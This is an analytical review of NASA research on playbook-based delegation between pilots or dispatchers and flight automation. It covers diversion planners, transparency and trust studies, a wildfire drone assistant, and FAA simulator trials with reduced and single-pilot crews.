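The idea comes from American football, where a few words can start a complicated movement because every player has already learned and rehearsed it. *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* (Shively and Sadler, 2020) reproduces a page from the 1927 playbook of Amos Alonzo Stagg, who coached at the University of Chicago.

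Military researchers applied this to uncrewed aircraft. In the early 2000s DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted one person to control five or more combat drones in a realistic simulation. Nobody can steer five aircraft by joystick at once, and giving each drone its own crew would cancel much of the saving. A single-pilot airline would likewise lose much of its saving if each flight needed its own ground staff.

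The theory behind the plays comes from Christopher Miller of Smart Information Flow Technologies, which owns the Playbook trademark, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) based delegation to automation on delegation between people. A manager can hand an experienced assistant a whole job or any part of it because both know how the job divides into tasks and subtasks. Miller and Parasuraman argued that people and automation need the same understanding, which they called a shared hierarchical task model. Diverting a flight, for example, includes choosing an airport, which includes checking its weather and runways. An operator with such a model could delegate the whole diversion or only the weather check.

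A supervisor can name a goal and leave the method open, prescribe a method, specify actions to include or avoid, or state priorities, such as saving time over saving fuel. The subordinate then does as asked or reports that it can't. The sliders on NASA's diversion planner are one way to state priorities.

Older theories placed a system on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Miller and Parasuraman instead described a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions across tasks. This fits an airliner better, because its software may balance the fuel without being asked while only the captain decides where to land.

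Miller (2014) pointed out in *Delegation and transparency* that operators would save no mental effort by using automation if they had to follow everything it did and why. He proposed letting the act of delegation determine what the automation reports. A captain who has delegated a diversion to a particular airport needs to hear that its runway has closed, but probably not that each routine check went as expected.

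### What the early experiments found

The first experiments used games and simulated drones. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested people commanding teams of robots in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. The people and robots did better when the player could either call a play or direct robots individually.

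Shively and Sadler describe a military simulation that compared plays with two other ways of attacking a target:

- With separate tools, the operator armed a laser, pointed it at the target, sent the coordinates to an armed drone, switched to that drone, armed the missile and fired.
- With scripts, which automated parts of the sequence, the operator selected the laser script, switched drones, armed the weapons and fired.
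- With plays, the operator selected "Prosecute Target" and fired.

Operators reacted faster with plays, hit more targets in a secondary task and gave lower workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because plays cut six actions to two and the play matched the task exactly. The results provide little evidence about events that match no play. The play left the decision to fire to a person, as NASA later did with the final action in a diversion.

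Flight demonstrations followed in California, first at Fort Ord in April 2009, where one operator supervised a real uncrewed helicopter, a real ground rover and two virtual aircraft. A second demonstration, at Fort Hunter Liggett in May 2011, used two real aircraft of different types and two virtual ones. One of its plays, "troops in contact", is for soldiers under fire. In Shively and Sadler's example, a single call sends one drone to keep watch and look for escape routes, another to supply a wider picture and a third to drop medical supplies. They say the 2009 demonstration reduced workload, but it had no comparison group, so the evidence for that is weak.

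### What a play contains

Ho, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*, define a play as a plan that combines goals, tasks and a strategy for allocating those tasks in a particular situation. A usable play also needs limits on what the automation may do and a planned response if something fails. The table applies all five parts to a weather diversion and compares them with the plays that Ames built into its ground station.

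| Part of a play | In a weather diversion | In the Ames station of 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Land at the most suitable open airport | Present, but operators didn't always understand it |
| Tasks | Find airports, agree on one, send the route, get clearance | An on-screen checklist |
| Who does each | Automation ranks airports, people choose, the captain calls the controller | Operator's tasks in white, automation's in blue |
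| Limits | No new route without a person's approval | The operator executed every recommendation |
| Response to failure | If the controller refuses the route, find another | No branches in the checklist |

### Who may change the division of work

Ames wanted adaptable automation, in which the human changes who does what, rather than adaptive automation, which changes its own role. Suppose a lone captain is dealing with an engine fire and doesn't answer two radio calls. An adaptable system waits for the captain to call a play that hands over the radio, while an adaptive one takes over the radio without being asked.

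With adaptable automation, the software doesn't have to infer what the person wants. Lachter and colleagues saw this as the advantage of plays, since the person changes the system's behaviour by calling one. The person also knows about the change because they ordered it. Miller and Parasuraman expected this kind of flexibility to improve situation awareness and overall performance, and to balance workload better. Balancing workload is a more modest aim than reducing it, because delegating is itself a task.

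That task is the main weakness of the adaptable approach, because captains have the least attention to spare for requesting help when they need it most. An adaptive system could step in then, but it might also take the radio from a captain who had heard both calls and was deliberately finishing something more urgent. Battiste and colleagues repeated Miller and Parasuraman's warning that adaptive systems inherently usurp the human's authority to delegate, but still planned to give their own software agent some adaptive abilities.

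An unconscious captain can't call a play, so a single-pilot airliner would need adaptive automation for at least that case. Tokadlı and Dorneich likewise want the automation to "check in" on the pilot, as a colleague would, and want the crew's tasks reallocated if the pilot's performance declines. The software would need a threshold for acting without being asked, which again has to balance the risk of slow help against the risk of false alarms.

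### Thirteen plays and a checklist

The Ames ground station offered operators 13 plays, each with its own preset weights for the diversion planner and its own white and blue checklist.

The weights need to differ because different emergencies require different things from an airport. Lachter and colleagues list situations ranging from a detour around weather to a cabin fire, and they distinguish a heart attack from a cut and failed anti-skid brakes from a failed radar altimeter. An aircraft with failed anti-skid brakes needs a long, dry runway, while one with a failed radar altimeter can use a shorter runway but may need better visibility.

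The team later installed a tablet in the cockpit that let pilots call a play by touch or voice. Calling a play opened what Shively (2017), in *Tech Activity Update*, called a smart checklist, in which the automation carried out some of the steps. The pilot calling the play is also flying the aircraft, so using the tablet takes time away from the instruments.

### A weather diversion as a play

Suppose a storm closes Chicago O'Hare while a single-pilot flight is on its way there. The steps below follow the ground station's procedure as Brandt and colleagues describe it. The last column adds ways each step could fail.

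| Step | Who acts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The flight turns red on the operator's list, meaning that it needs attention at once | Automation | Old weather data hide the closure, or 20 flights turn red together |
| 2. The operator contacts the captain and selects a play | Operator | The operator picks the play for a different event |
| 3. The planner ranks airports using the play's weights, and the checklist appears | Automation | The weights don't suit this flight, which is short of fuel |
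| 4. The operator reviews the ranking, adjusts the weights if necessary and agrees on an airport with the captain | Operator and captain | A hurried operator accepts the top airport unread, or sends too many flights to it |
| 5. The operator sends the route to the cockpit | Operator | The data link fails |
| 6. The captain asks air traffic control for clearance | Captain | The controller refuses |
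| 7. The operator decides how closely to keep following the flight | Operator | The operator lowers its priority, and the storm reaches the new airport |

Step 4 could lead to overcrowding at some airports. Brandt and colleagues name risk, fuel, weather, terrain, distance and facilities among the planner's factors, but not the number of other flights heading for the same airport. If 20 aircraft in the same area called the same play, the planner would tend to produce the same answer for all of them, and the operators or controllers would have to spread them out.

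In 2016, Shively and colleagues worked through a routine refusal at step 6, for a flight from San Francisco to O'Hare that needed a new route around a thunderstorm. The controller rejected the route because the flight had to arrive six minutes later. The captain asked the cockpit automation for ways to lose six minutes, and it offered two. Slowing down would save fuel but give the storm time to grow or move. Flying past the storm and then circling would burn more fuel but carry less risk of another detour. The captain chose to circle, the controller agreed, and the automation set the autopilot.

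To lose six minutes, the captain needed an extra exchange with the automation and a second call to the controller. A checklist that runs straight from "request clearance" to "fly the new route" includes neither step. With only that checklist, the captain would have had to work out the alternatives alone or call the ground operator, who might by then have moved on to another flight.

### Letting a play decide how much to do alone

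The next version of the software dealt with some of these gaps. NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) describes a display that draws a play as a network of steps, tracks how far along it is and lets the operator override how much the automation does. It also has a checklist that changes as the play progresses.

The play now came with a working agreement, the advance permission described in the previous section. NASA also added a fourth setting to auto, veto and select, called manual, in which the operator does the task. Operators set thresholds for measures such as risk, delay and fuel. The software checks each possible solution against these thresholds and ranks the solutions first by how much automation they allow, then by the measure the operator considers most important.

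The order of sorting matters. An operator concerned mainly with delay might let the automation act alone if a new route adds no more than 10 minutes and 500 pounds of fuel, and use the veto setting for anything up to 20 minutes and 1,000 pounds, with the stricter result deciding the setting.

| Route | Delay | Extra fuel | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 minutes | 450 lb | Auto |
| B | 3 minutes | 600 lb | Veto |

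Route B has a third of the delay, and many dispatchers would gladly burn an extra 150 pounds of fuel for that. But route A comes first because the automation is allowed to fly it without asking, so it would do so and inform the operator afterwards. Each threshold is reasonable by itself, but together they produce a result the operator didn't want. An airline would have to test its thresholds together on past diversions before relying on them.

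A working agreement combines the two approaches to changing roles. The software chooses the level of automation for each event, as in adaptive automation, but it follows rules that a person set beforehand. The person knows that the software can act alone, but may well be surprised when it does.

### Playbook delegation in a single-pilot cockpit

In 2021 Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa reported an evaluation of a Playbook interface for single-pilot flight. Their autonomous co-pilot shared responsibility, authority and tasks with the human pilot, who could call plays and modify them during flight. Matessa was also the lead author of the NASA concept paper.

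The team based the design on interviews with four licensed pilots and an analysis of existing documents. It used these to model how a two-pilot crew makes decisions, extended the models to one pilot with an autonomous partner, and derived 33 requirements covering coordination, the allocation of tasks and authority, displays, training and regulation. Twenty pilots then tried the prototype in a flight simulator and discussed it afterwards.

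The pilots preferred the Playbook interface for working with the autonomous co-pilot and relied on it to see what the co-pilot was doing and why. They were willing to give the co-pilot as many tasks as possible, and did not think their workload would be much higher than in a two-pilot crew. But they wanted the co-pilot to participate more in decisions and talk more like a person. Some changed their minds about working with an autonomous co-pilot, but the pilots still preferred a human one.

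Those are opinions, and neither the abstract nor the later account by Tokadlı and Dorneich reports a measure of whether the pilots made better decisions or caught more errors. The low workload is also not entirely reassuring, because pilots who delegate nearly everything become supervisors, as these pilots said they had, and risk losing track of what the automation is doing. Plays do not prevent pilots from delegating all the interesting work. Testing whether pilots lose track in this way would require a long, quiet flight followed by a sudden failure that the automation had missed.

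The pilots' preference for human conversation challenges the playbook idea itself. A play is efficient because it replaces discussion with a short call, but the pilots also wanted the discussion, particularly when making decisions. A list of prepared plans can supply only what its writers thought to include.

### Where plays run out

Brandt and colleagues wrote their 13 plays for the events in their own script, so every emergency an operator met had a matching play. The simulation therefore couldn't show what operators would do in an emergency without one. Under Miller and Parasuraman's theory, they could delegate smaller tasks instead. An operator facing an unusual combination of faults could still ask the automation to find the nearest long runway or monitor the fuel. But this works only if the software can do each task separately and the operator has practised giving such orders, since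 people who always call whole plays may forget that they can delegate the smaller tasks.

Calling the wrong play can be worse than calling none. A fuel imbalance alert, for instance, can require opposite responses depending on the cause. If the engines have burned fuel unevenly, the usual remedy is to feed both from the fuller wing tank. In an example by Shively and colleagues, the automation instead finds a leak in the left tank, so it feeds the engines from that tank to use the fuel before it escapes.

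In August 2001 the two pilots of Air Transat flight 236 treated a leak at the right engine as an ordinary fuel imbalance. They fed the engine with fuel from the other side and lost that fuel too. Both engines stopped over the Atlantic, and the crew glided to a landing in the Azores. With a play, a crew could make the same mistake faster, because one call would start every step. A play could also prevent the mistake if its first task were to check for a leak. In the 2016 example, the captain asks the automation for a diagnosis before delegating anything.

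Adding such checks means adding branches, which Brandt and colleagues were already planning. A play with five yes-or-no questions in a row can have up to 2⁵ = 32 paths, and one with ten can have 1,024. Someone has to assign the tasks on every path and test it, and operators have to recognise which path they are on. Thirteen simple checklists are much easier to learn, so some of their simplicity is worth keeping. A reasonable compromise would be to branch only where failures are most common or most harmful, such as at a refused clearance or a suspected leak, and to hand control back to the operator everywhere else.

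Plays can also conflict with each other. In 2017 Shively listed managing several plays at once, each with several aircraft, among the goals for the reusable software agent. A storm might call for a diversion play for 20 flights, one of which also needs a play for a sick passenger. The two plays would use different weights for that flight and might recommend different airports. The operator could resolve one such conflict by moving a slider, but resolving several at once would take the attention that plays were supposed to save.

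## Simulator tests of the teaming principles

In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*, the station's designers predicted that the teaming features would improve teamwork and so increase operators' trust in the automation and their reliance on it. This should then reduce workload, improve situation awareness and, finally, improve performance. Researchers at Ames and its partner organisations tested parts of this prediction with dispatchers and pilots. Most of their results concern trust and workload, and much of the evidence is what participants said about the tools.

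### Thirty aircraft, with and without the features

In summer 2016, four dispatchers and two airline pilots tried the teaming tools at the ground station. After about three and a half hours of training, each person worked two 50-minute sessions, tracking up to 30 aircraft over the western United States while other people acted as the pilots. About six flights in each session had to divert, for reasons such as an open cargo door, a fire or a sick passenger.

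Each operator completed one session with the teaming features and one without, and the order varied between operators. Both sessions used versions of the same automation, which let operators call plays and see a ranked list of airports. The teaming features added a table of the factors behind the ranking, sliders for changing their weights, and an on-screen checklist that replaced a paper one.

The published accounts disagree about whether the plainer version gave reasons for an airport's risk rating. Brandt and colleagues write that both versions had a window with reasons for the selected airport's rating. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, analyses how the operators behaved in the same test and describes a plainer version that showed the airport's weather broadcast and no reasons. If Brandt and colleagues are right, the two versions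 were more alike and the test was less likely to find a difference.

After each session, the operators rated the planner and their own decisions from 1 to 9:

| Average rating | With features | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Would rely on it for a hard, urgent task | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |
| Found its recommended diversions acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
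| Confident that its recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Confident that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |

All five averages were higher with the features, but only the last difference is statistically significant. The two differences of 1.34 points are almost as large but not significant, because individuals' answers varied more. With six people, a comparison like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. The non-significant results are therefore weak evidence either for or against a benefit from the features.

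The significant result concerns operators' confidence, which can rise without their decisions improving. A clear table of reasons for a poor choice may only make an operator more confident in it.

At the end of the test day, all six operators preferred the version with the features. On a scale from 1 (strongly preferring the plainer version) to 9 (strongly preferring the features), their average ratings were between 8.33 and 8.67 for keeping up with important issues, situation awareness, combining information, workload and efficiency. One said that no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why".

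They were more cautious about the planner. Four of the six agreed that its recommendations generally matched what they would have recommended. They were reluctant to let it make diversion decisions for them, and one said it still "needs some TLC to be trusted". Another wanted the paper checklist within reach as well as the electronic one.

### Longer decisions

Strybel and colleagues asked the operators to rate their workload from 1 to 5 at regular intervals during each session. The ratings were lower with the features, which fits the operators' preferences. But the operators took longer to send each new route, averaging 101 seconds with the features and 64 seconds without them (p = .026).

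Cameras on the displays recorded where operators looked. For each route change, operators looked at the planner for 54 seconds with the features and 28 seconds without them. They looked at other displays, such as flight instruments and airport charts, for 10 seconds with the features and 16 seconds without them (p = .06). The features seem to have drawn attention to the planner and perhaps away from information that operators could have used to check it.

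Adjusting the sliders accounts for only part of the extra time. Operators who did not adjust them still looked at the planner for about 42 seconds, so reading the explanation probably took much of the extra time. Five of the six operators changed the weight on distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory, but no more than two adjusted any weights in each of the other events. The preset weights in the play for a lavatory fire may have been unsuitable.

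The extra 37 seconds or so matters little for a single diversion, since an airliner cruising at 480 knots covers about 5 nautical miles in that time. But if one operator had to divert 20 aircraft around a storm, the last captain would wait more than 12 minutes longer.

Battiste and colleagues cite the eye-gaze data and the ratings as evidence of lower workload. But operators spent longer on each decision and looked at the planner for twice as long, which is hard to reconcile with lower workload. Strybel and colleagues had recorded gaze mainly to see which displays people used. They ended by asking whether the extra time led to better diversions, which they had not measured.

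### The features in the cockpit

Researchers next tested the planner, alerts and plays on a tablet in a cockpit simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three off-nominal scenarios with these features and three without, at low, medium and high difficulty. Each scenario lasted about 15 minutes. The version without them listed four possible airports but gave no reasons, and pilots used paper checklists.

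The pilots significantly preferred the features, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in the pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust. In the abstract, however, they write that pilots reported less workload and easier diversion decisions, and that the features increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it is not. Testing the claim about trust would require comparing pilots' trust when the planner was right with their trust when it was wrong, and they report no such comparison.

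Part of the contradiction may come from how the researchers asked about workload. Pilots filled in the NASA Task Load Index right after each flight but compared the two versions only at the end. A pilot could remember the features as helpful without having rated those flights as easier. The ratings made after each flight are better evidence, because the pilot had just done the work and was not comparing a new tool with an old one.

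Cover, Reichlen and colleagues, in *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming*, also found that pilots favoured the features overall. At the end, pilots strongly preferred the features on four of five questions, but not on the one about situation awareness. In the ratings after each flight, workload tended to be slightly higher with the features, among both pilots with more than 10,000 flying hours and those with fewer. The difference was not significant, but it is at odds with the abstract's claim about workload.

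Many pilots said the planner was useful for confirming what they already meant to do. They also found its explanations incomplete because the tablet's map did not show storms, so they sometimes wondered why a suggested route avoided what looked like clear air.

The pilots' behaviour was more mixed than their opinions. They took about the same time to resolve the problems with both versions. With the features, they spent about 47% of that time looking at the tablet, compared with 34% without them, and less time on paper documents. Five of the twelve pilots never moved a slider, and two more moved one in only one scenario, although the sliders were the main means of two-way communication.

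Pilots were also less willing to follow the planner in the most severe events, which included medical emergencies and a fire in a wheel well. With the features, four of the twelve took its first choice in those events, and another four rejected all its suggestions. Without the features, six took the first choice and three rejected everything. The explanations may have helped pilots spot unsuitable advice, or the pilots may have been too busy to read them. Nobody scored the airports the pilots chose, so it isn't clear which is true.

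### Explanations, trust and checking

Three reports deal more directly with transparency. In the earliest, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, asked 12 commercial pilots to judge diversions suggested by the Emergency Landing Planner. The pilots clicked through slides instead of flying, and there was no time limit. They saw one of three versions in each scenario:

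- the facts about each airport and route
- the facts and an estimated chance of landing at the first attempt
- the facts, the estimate and the reasons for it.

Pilots' trust rose with the amount of explanation, though only the difference between the first and last versions was clearly significant. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons.

In half of the scenarios, the pilots had a relevant fact that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger was seriously ill, but the planner considered only flight safety. Its ranking was therefore unreliable, and a good explanation should not have persuaded pilots to follow it. Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking of the airports with the planner's, using a correlation in which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

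| Match with the planner's ranking | Facts only | Facts and estimate | Facts, estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The bottom right figure is worrying because, when the planner gave reasons, pilots' rankings moved closer to its own even though the planner was missing something important. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too convincing. The designers hoped that transparency would help people recognise when automation is wrong, and here it may have done the opposite. But the change was not statistically significant, and with only 12 pilots it could easily be chance.

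*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a later, more realistic experiment. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and had to find airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. The planner was now the ACFP, and the three levels of explanation were much the same as before. For three of the aircraft, the best airport offered at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt, but for the other three it offered only 40–65%.

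Trust again rose with explanation. In *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017) analysed the trust ratings from this experiment and found that pilots trusted the version without explanations less if they had already used one with explanations. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from pilots' disappointment at losing information, which pilots who had never seen the explanations would not feel.

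Sadler and colleagues also recorded what the pilots did. Without any explanation, pilots checked the airport's weather report or approach chart for 62–65% of recommendations. With the estimate, or the estimate and reasons, they did so for 28–44%. They also looked at alternative airports less often, but only when the planner rated the risk as low:

| Pilots who looked at alternatives | No explanation | Estimate | Estimate and reasons |
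|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk recommendation | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk recommendation | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The pilots evidently used the estimate to decide where to spend their time, which is sensible if the estimate is reliable. Adding reasons raised trust but made almost no further difference to checking. Sadler and colleagues think the pilots believed the planner's risk estimate but, when the risk was high, doubted that the planner had found the best option.

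Sadler and colleagues also claim more in their abstract than their results support. They report that explanations increased agreement with the planner, but the effect was not significant. Pilots already followed 73–95% of the planner's recommendations, which left little room for an increase.

The larger problem is that the planner's first choice was always the safest airport by its own calculation, so pilots who checked less saved time and lost nothing in this experiment. On a real flight, a planner with an old weather report or no information about a sick passenger could recommend the wrong airport, and a pilot who skipped the check would miss the error.

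Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Sadler's and Lyons's results show that explanations raise trust, but not whether they calibrate it, because trusting the automation was never a mistake in their studies. Ho and colleagues' slides report the closest test of calibration, but the result is ambiguous.

### An assistant for wildfire drones

Ames researchers have since applied the same ideas to drones. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2024), Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with a software assistant and two without.

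The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent chat messages when the score changed. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. At a score of 50, the assistant recommended a play, such as returning a drone to base, and selected the relevant drones. The pilot decided whether to carry out the play. In the simpler trials one drone's battery drained too fast, and in the harder ones falling visibility affected all four drones.

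Pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust after each trial were almost identical with and without the assistant. But their behaviour was very different:

| Pilots who carried out a play | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One battery draining too fast | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Falling visibility for all drones | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in objective performance, and give response times only as averages. These averages leave out pilots who never responded, so they don't show the most important difference, which is whether pilots responded at all. In the first row, however, eight pilots acted only with the assistant and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of a split that one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. For visibility, five pilots changed in the same direction,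 which gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.

The pilots' opinions were a poor guide to what they had missed. After the trials without the assistant, seven of the ten said the display gave them the information they needed, but eight had done nothing about the failing battery. At least five pilots were therefore satisfied with the display even though they had overlooked the battery problem or left it unresolved. The pilots also rated their workload as low, perhaps partly because those who had not noticed the emergency had less to do.

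These trials are the clearest evidence in the series that a teaming tool improved performance, but they are limited evidence for teamwork, because an ordinary alarm for batteries and visibility might have produced much of the same benefit. The assistant's messages and recommendations were scripted and appropriate. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommended plays, and the tenth acted before the recommendation arrived. So the trials can't show what the pilots would have done if the assistant had recommended the wrong play or missed the battery fault.

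Dulchinos and colleagues planned larger studies with faster and more complicated disaster missions. NASA's wildfire work has also turned to managing the airspace that firefighting drones share, and Bakowski, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested a system for this in *Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System*. Commercial UAV News reports that, in research presented to another NASA-sponsored group in 2025, communication demands affected operators' workload and performance more than the number of drones did. A later simulator test of the assistant with little radio traffic could therefore make supervising four drones look easier than it is.

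### What a decisive test would measure

Strybel and colleagues wrote that a proper evaluation needs operators with different levels of skill, normal and off-nominal flights, long-term use, enough participants to detect changes, and measures of performance as well as opinion. None of the tests above meets all these conditions. A trial of 12 people who each use both versions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a few hours of use can't reveal the complacency that may develop over months.

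The missing measure is whether the features help people to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Consider two invented displays, each tested on 20 recommendations, of which 16 are good and 4 are bad:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Agreement with the planner | 90% | 75% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 85% |

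Display A would score higher on agreement, and probably on trust and speed, although operators make more mistakes with it. Even the percentage of correct decisions understates the difference between the displays if accepting a bad airport does more harm than rejecting a good one.

Experimenters would have to plant the bad recommendations, because a reasonably good planner makes too few on its own. At the ground station, the six operators handled about 36 diversions with the features. If the planner were badly wrong once in 20 times, together they would have encountered only about two errors. But planting many errors would teach the operators to distrust the planner, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

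Researchers could avoid this by giving each person a long run of good advice followed by a single bad recommendation. Each person would then supply only one result, so the experiment would have to be large. If 60% of operators accepted the bad advice with one display and 30% with the other, researchers would need about 42 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 84 people is 14 times as many as in the ground-station test.

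The researchers would also need a standard for judging airports that is independent of the planner. Independent experts could rate the airports, or the simulation could continue to landing and record the result. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the Emergency Landing Planner that came closer to this. In very bad weather, pilots generally made faster and better decisions with the planner, and those who chose a long runway over a safer option tended to crash. Such outcomes are much more informative than a preference score. For a sick passenger, the equivalent measure would be the time taken to reach a suitable hospital.

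Testing the features separately would show which ones help. The ground-station version combined a table of reasons, adjustable weights and an electronic checklist, and any of these could have produced the higher confidence. Testing every combination of the three would take eight versions. A smaller experiment could start with the checklist alone, because pilots and dispatchers liked it and it is cheap to build. The weight sliders also need testing, since so many pilots ignored them.

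Finally, neither the ground-station test nor the cockpit test included a two-pilot crew for comparison. Both compared a planner that gave reasons with one that gave fewer or none. Even if the added reasons greatly improved performance, a lone pilot could still perform much worse than two pilots working together.

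## Simulator flights with one pilot removed: NASA and the FAA

While the Ames tests compared different sets of tools, researchers at NASA Langley and the FAA compared crews of different sizes. They took one pilot out of an ordinary two-pilot cockpit and gave the remaining pilot an emergency to handle. They wanted data on how pilots prevent accidents, because the 2012 discussion groups had lacked it.

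NASA and the FAA ran the flights in the FAA's Boeing 737-800 simulator in Oklahoma City, which has a moving cockpit realistic enough for airline training. The 36 airline pilots who took part were all men who already flew the 737-800. They flew in 18 crews, each with a captain and first officer from the same airline. They brought their own airlines' checklists and received no extra training.

Every flight followed the same route from Denver to Albuquerque, which took about 85 minutes and skirted storms over the Rocky Mountains. A live controller talked to the crews by radio, and a member of the research team played the dispatcher. Each crew began with a normal two-pilot flight. Over two days, the crews then met six kinds of failure in three arrangements:

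- **Two-pilot crew:** the captain and first officer both worked throughout.
- **Reduced crew:** the first officer flew while the captain rested in the next seat, wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight. The captain could rejoin only after a fixed two-minute delay.
- **Single pilot:** a captain or first officer flew alone from the left seat.

Two of the failures, unreliable airspeed readings and an engine fuel leak, set off no alarm at first. A hydraulic leak and a broken generator drive shaft set off alarms but left one autopilot available. The two hardest failures, the loss of both generators and a runaway rudder trim, left no autopilot available. In a runaway rudder trim, the system that holds the rudder steady moves by itself and pushes the nose sideways.

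### The hydraulic leak

The 737 has two main hydraulic systems, A and B, plus a standby. Either main system can move all the flight controls, so losing system A is not immediately dangerous. But system A also lowers the landing gear, steers the nose wheel and powers one of the two autopilots.

In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe a large hydraulic leak that began at 36,000 feet, about five minutes before the planned descent. Warning lights came on, and autopilot A disconnected. Someone had to fly by hand or switch to autopilot B, find the right checklist in the handbook, and later lower the landing gear manually.

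Two-pilot crews started the right checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, while the other two groups averaged 2.9 and 3.4 minutes (p = .003). Much of the reduced crews' delay came from the experimenters' two-minute wait, because five of the six first officers didn't start the checklist until the captain was back. Without that wait, reduced crews were about as quick as two-pilot crews. The lone pilots had to fly by hand while they got out the handbook and looked for the page.

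The time pilots took to complete the checklist after starting it did not differ significantly between groups. The group averages ranged from 2.5 to 4.1 minutes, and lone pilots' times varied most. But with only six runs in each group, the study could easily have missed a real delay of a minute or more.

No two-pilot crew missed a checklist item. One first officer flying alone forgot a steering switch, and one captain flying alone forgot to move the landing gear lever, which set off a warning during the landing. In one reduced crew, the first officer had the checklist open but didn't tell the returning captain where to begin. The captain assumed the first part was complete, so nobody switched off the hydraulic pumps or turned on the standby rudder. An overheating pump could have burned out or started a fire.

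Two of the pilots flying alone lost track of their altitude. One, a captain, asked the controller for a holding pattern to work on the problem. He meant to select the mode that holds altitude but chose one that could take the aircraft down to 9,000 feet, the altitude he had already set. When he slowed down for the hold, the aircraft descended almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. "I was convinced I was in a different mode," he said afterwards. Controllers normally keep aircraft at that height 1,000 feet apart vertically, so on a real flight he could have descended through another aircraft's altitude.

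The other was a first officer. About 40 seconds after the alarm, the controller cleared him to descend to 9,000 feet. He set the new altitude, declared an emergency and turned to the checklist, with no autopilot on and his hands off the controls. At the planned descent point, the throttles closed automatically and the aircraft started down. Almost ten minutes and 12,000 feet later, he read in the checklist that autopilot B was available and switched it on. The aircraft stayed within its clearance only because it was well balanced and the controller had already approved the descent.

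All 18 crews continued to Albuquerque and landed safely. Kramer and colleagues caution that the failure may have looked easier than it would be elsewhere, because the aircraft was already close to its destination with the route loaded.

### The electrical failures

In the drive shaft failure, the problem was working out what had gone wrong. The shaft that turns the left generator broke, and the right generator could not take over the whole load. Lights for several systems came on, and the aircraft began cutting power to other systems without indicating which ones. The important checklist was the one for disconnecting the broken drive, to prevent further damage and a possible engine fire.

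Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* that four of the six two-pilot crews ran that checklist before landing, compared with two of six reduced crews and two of six lone pilots. One lone pilot was so busy that he ran no checklist. These results are what one would expect if a second pilot helps with diagnosis, but the evidence is thin. If crew size made no difference, at least four of the eight successes would fall in the two-pilot group by chance about 20% of the time. Lone pilots also started their first checklist as quickly as two-pilot crews, after about 100 seconds, though it was usually the wrong one.

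Seven of the 18 crews let the cabin lose pressure, and five of those seven, including all three lone pilots, didn't put on their oxygen masks. In the worst of these cases, the warning sounded at 15,420 feet and the aircraft took more than three and a half minutes to descend to 10,000 feet. Some pilots said that in a real aircraft their ears would have popped and warned them sooner.

Losing both generators was much harder. The battery could power a few instruments for at least 30 minutes, and only the pilot in the left seat had a working main display. That pilot had to fly by hand at night in bad weather and land without landing lights.

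In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues used a scenario in which a less obvious airport had better weather. Denver, the obvious choice, had thunderstorms and cloud down to 500 feet, while the cloud base at Grand Junction, Colorado, was at 10,000 feet. Controllers had instructions to mention Grand Junction to any crew that asked for better weather.

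All six lone pilots quickly chose Denver without looking for better weather nearby. Their speed could look efficient, but Denver was the worse choice. Three of the six two-pilot crews asked about the weather, and three landed at Grand Junction. The difference might have been larger if the controllers had not failed to pass on the information in two early runs.

Every crew's approach was unstable at some point below 1,000 feet. The lone pilots' average error on the descent path was close to one dot, the deviation that would normally require a crew to break off the landing. The two-pilot and reduced crews had someone to coach the pilot flying, and crews that coached well were much more successful.

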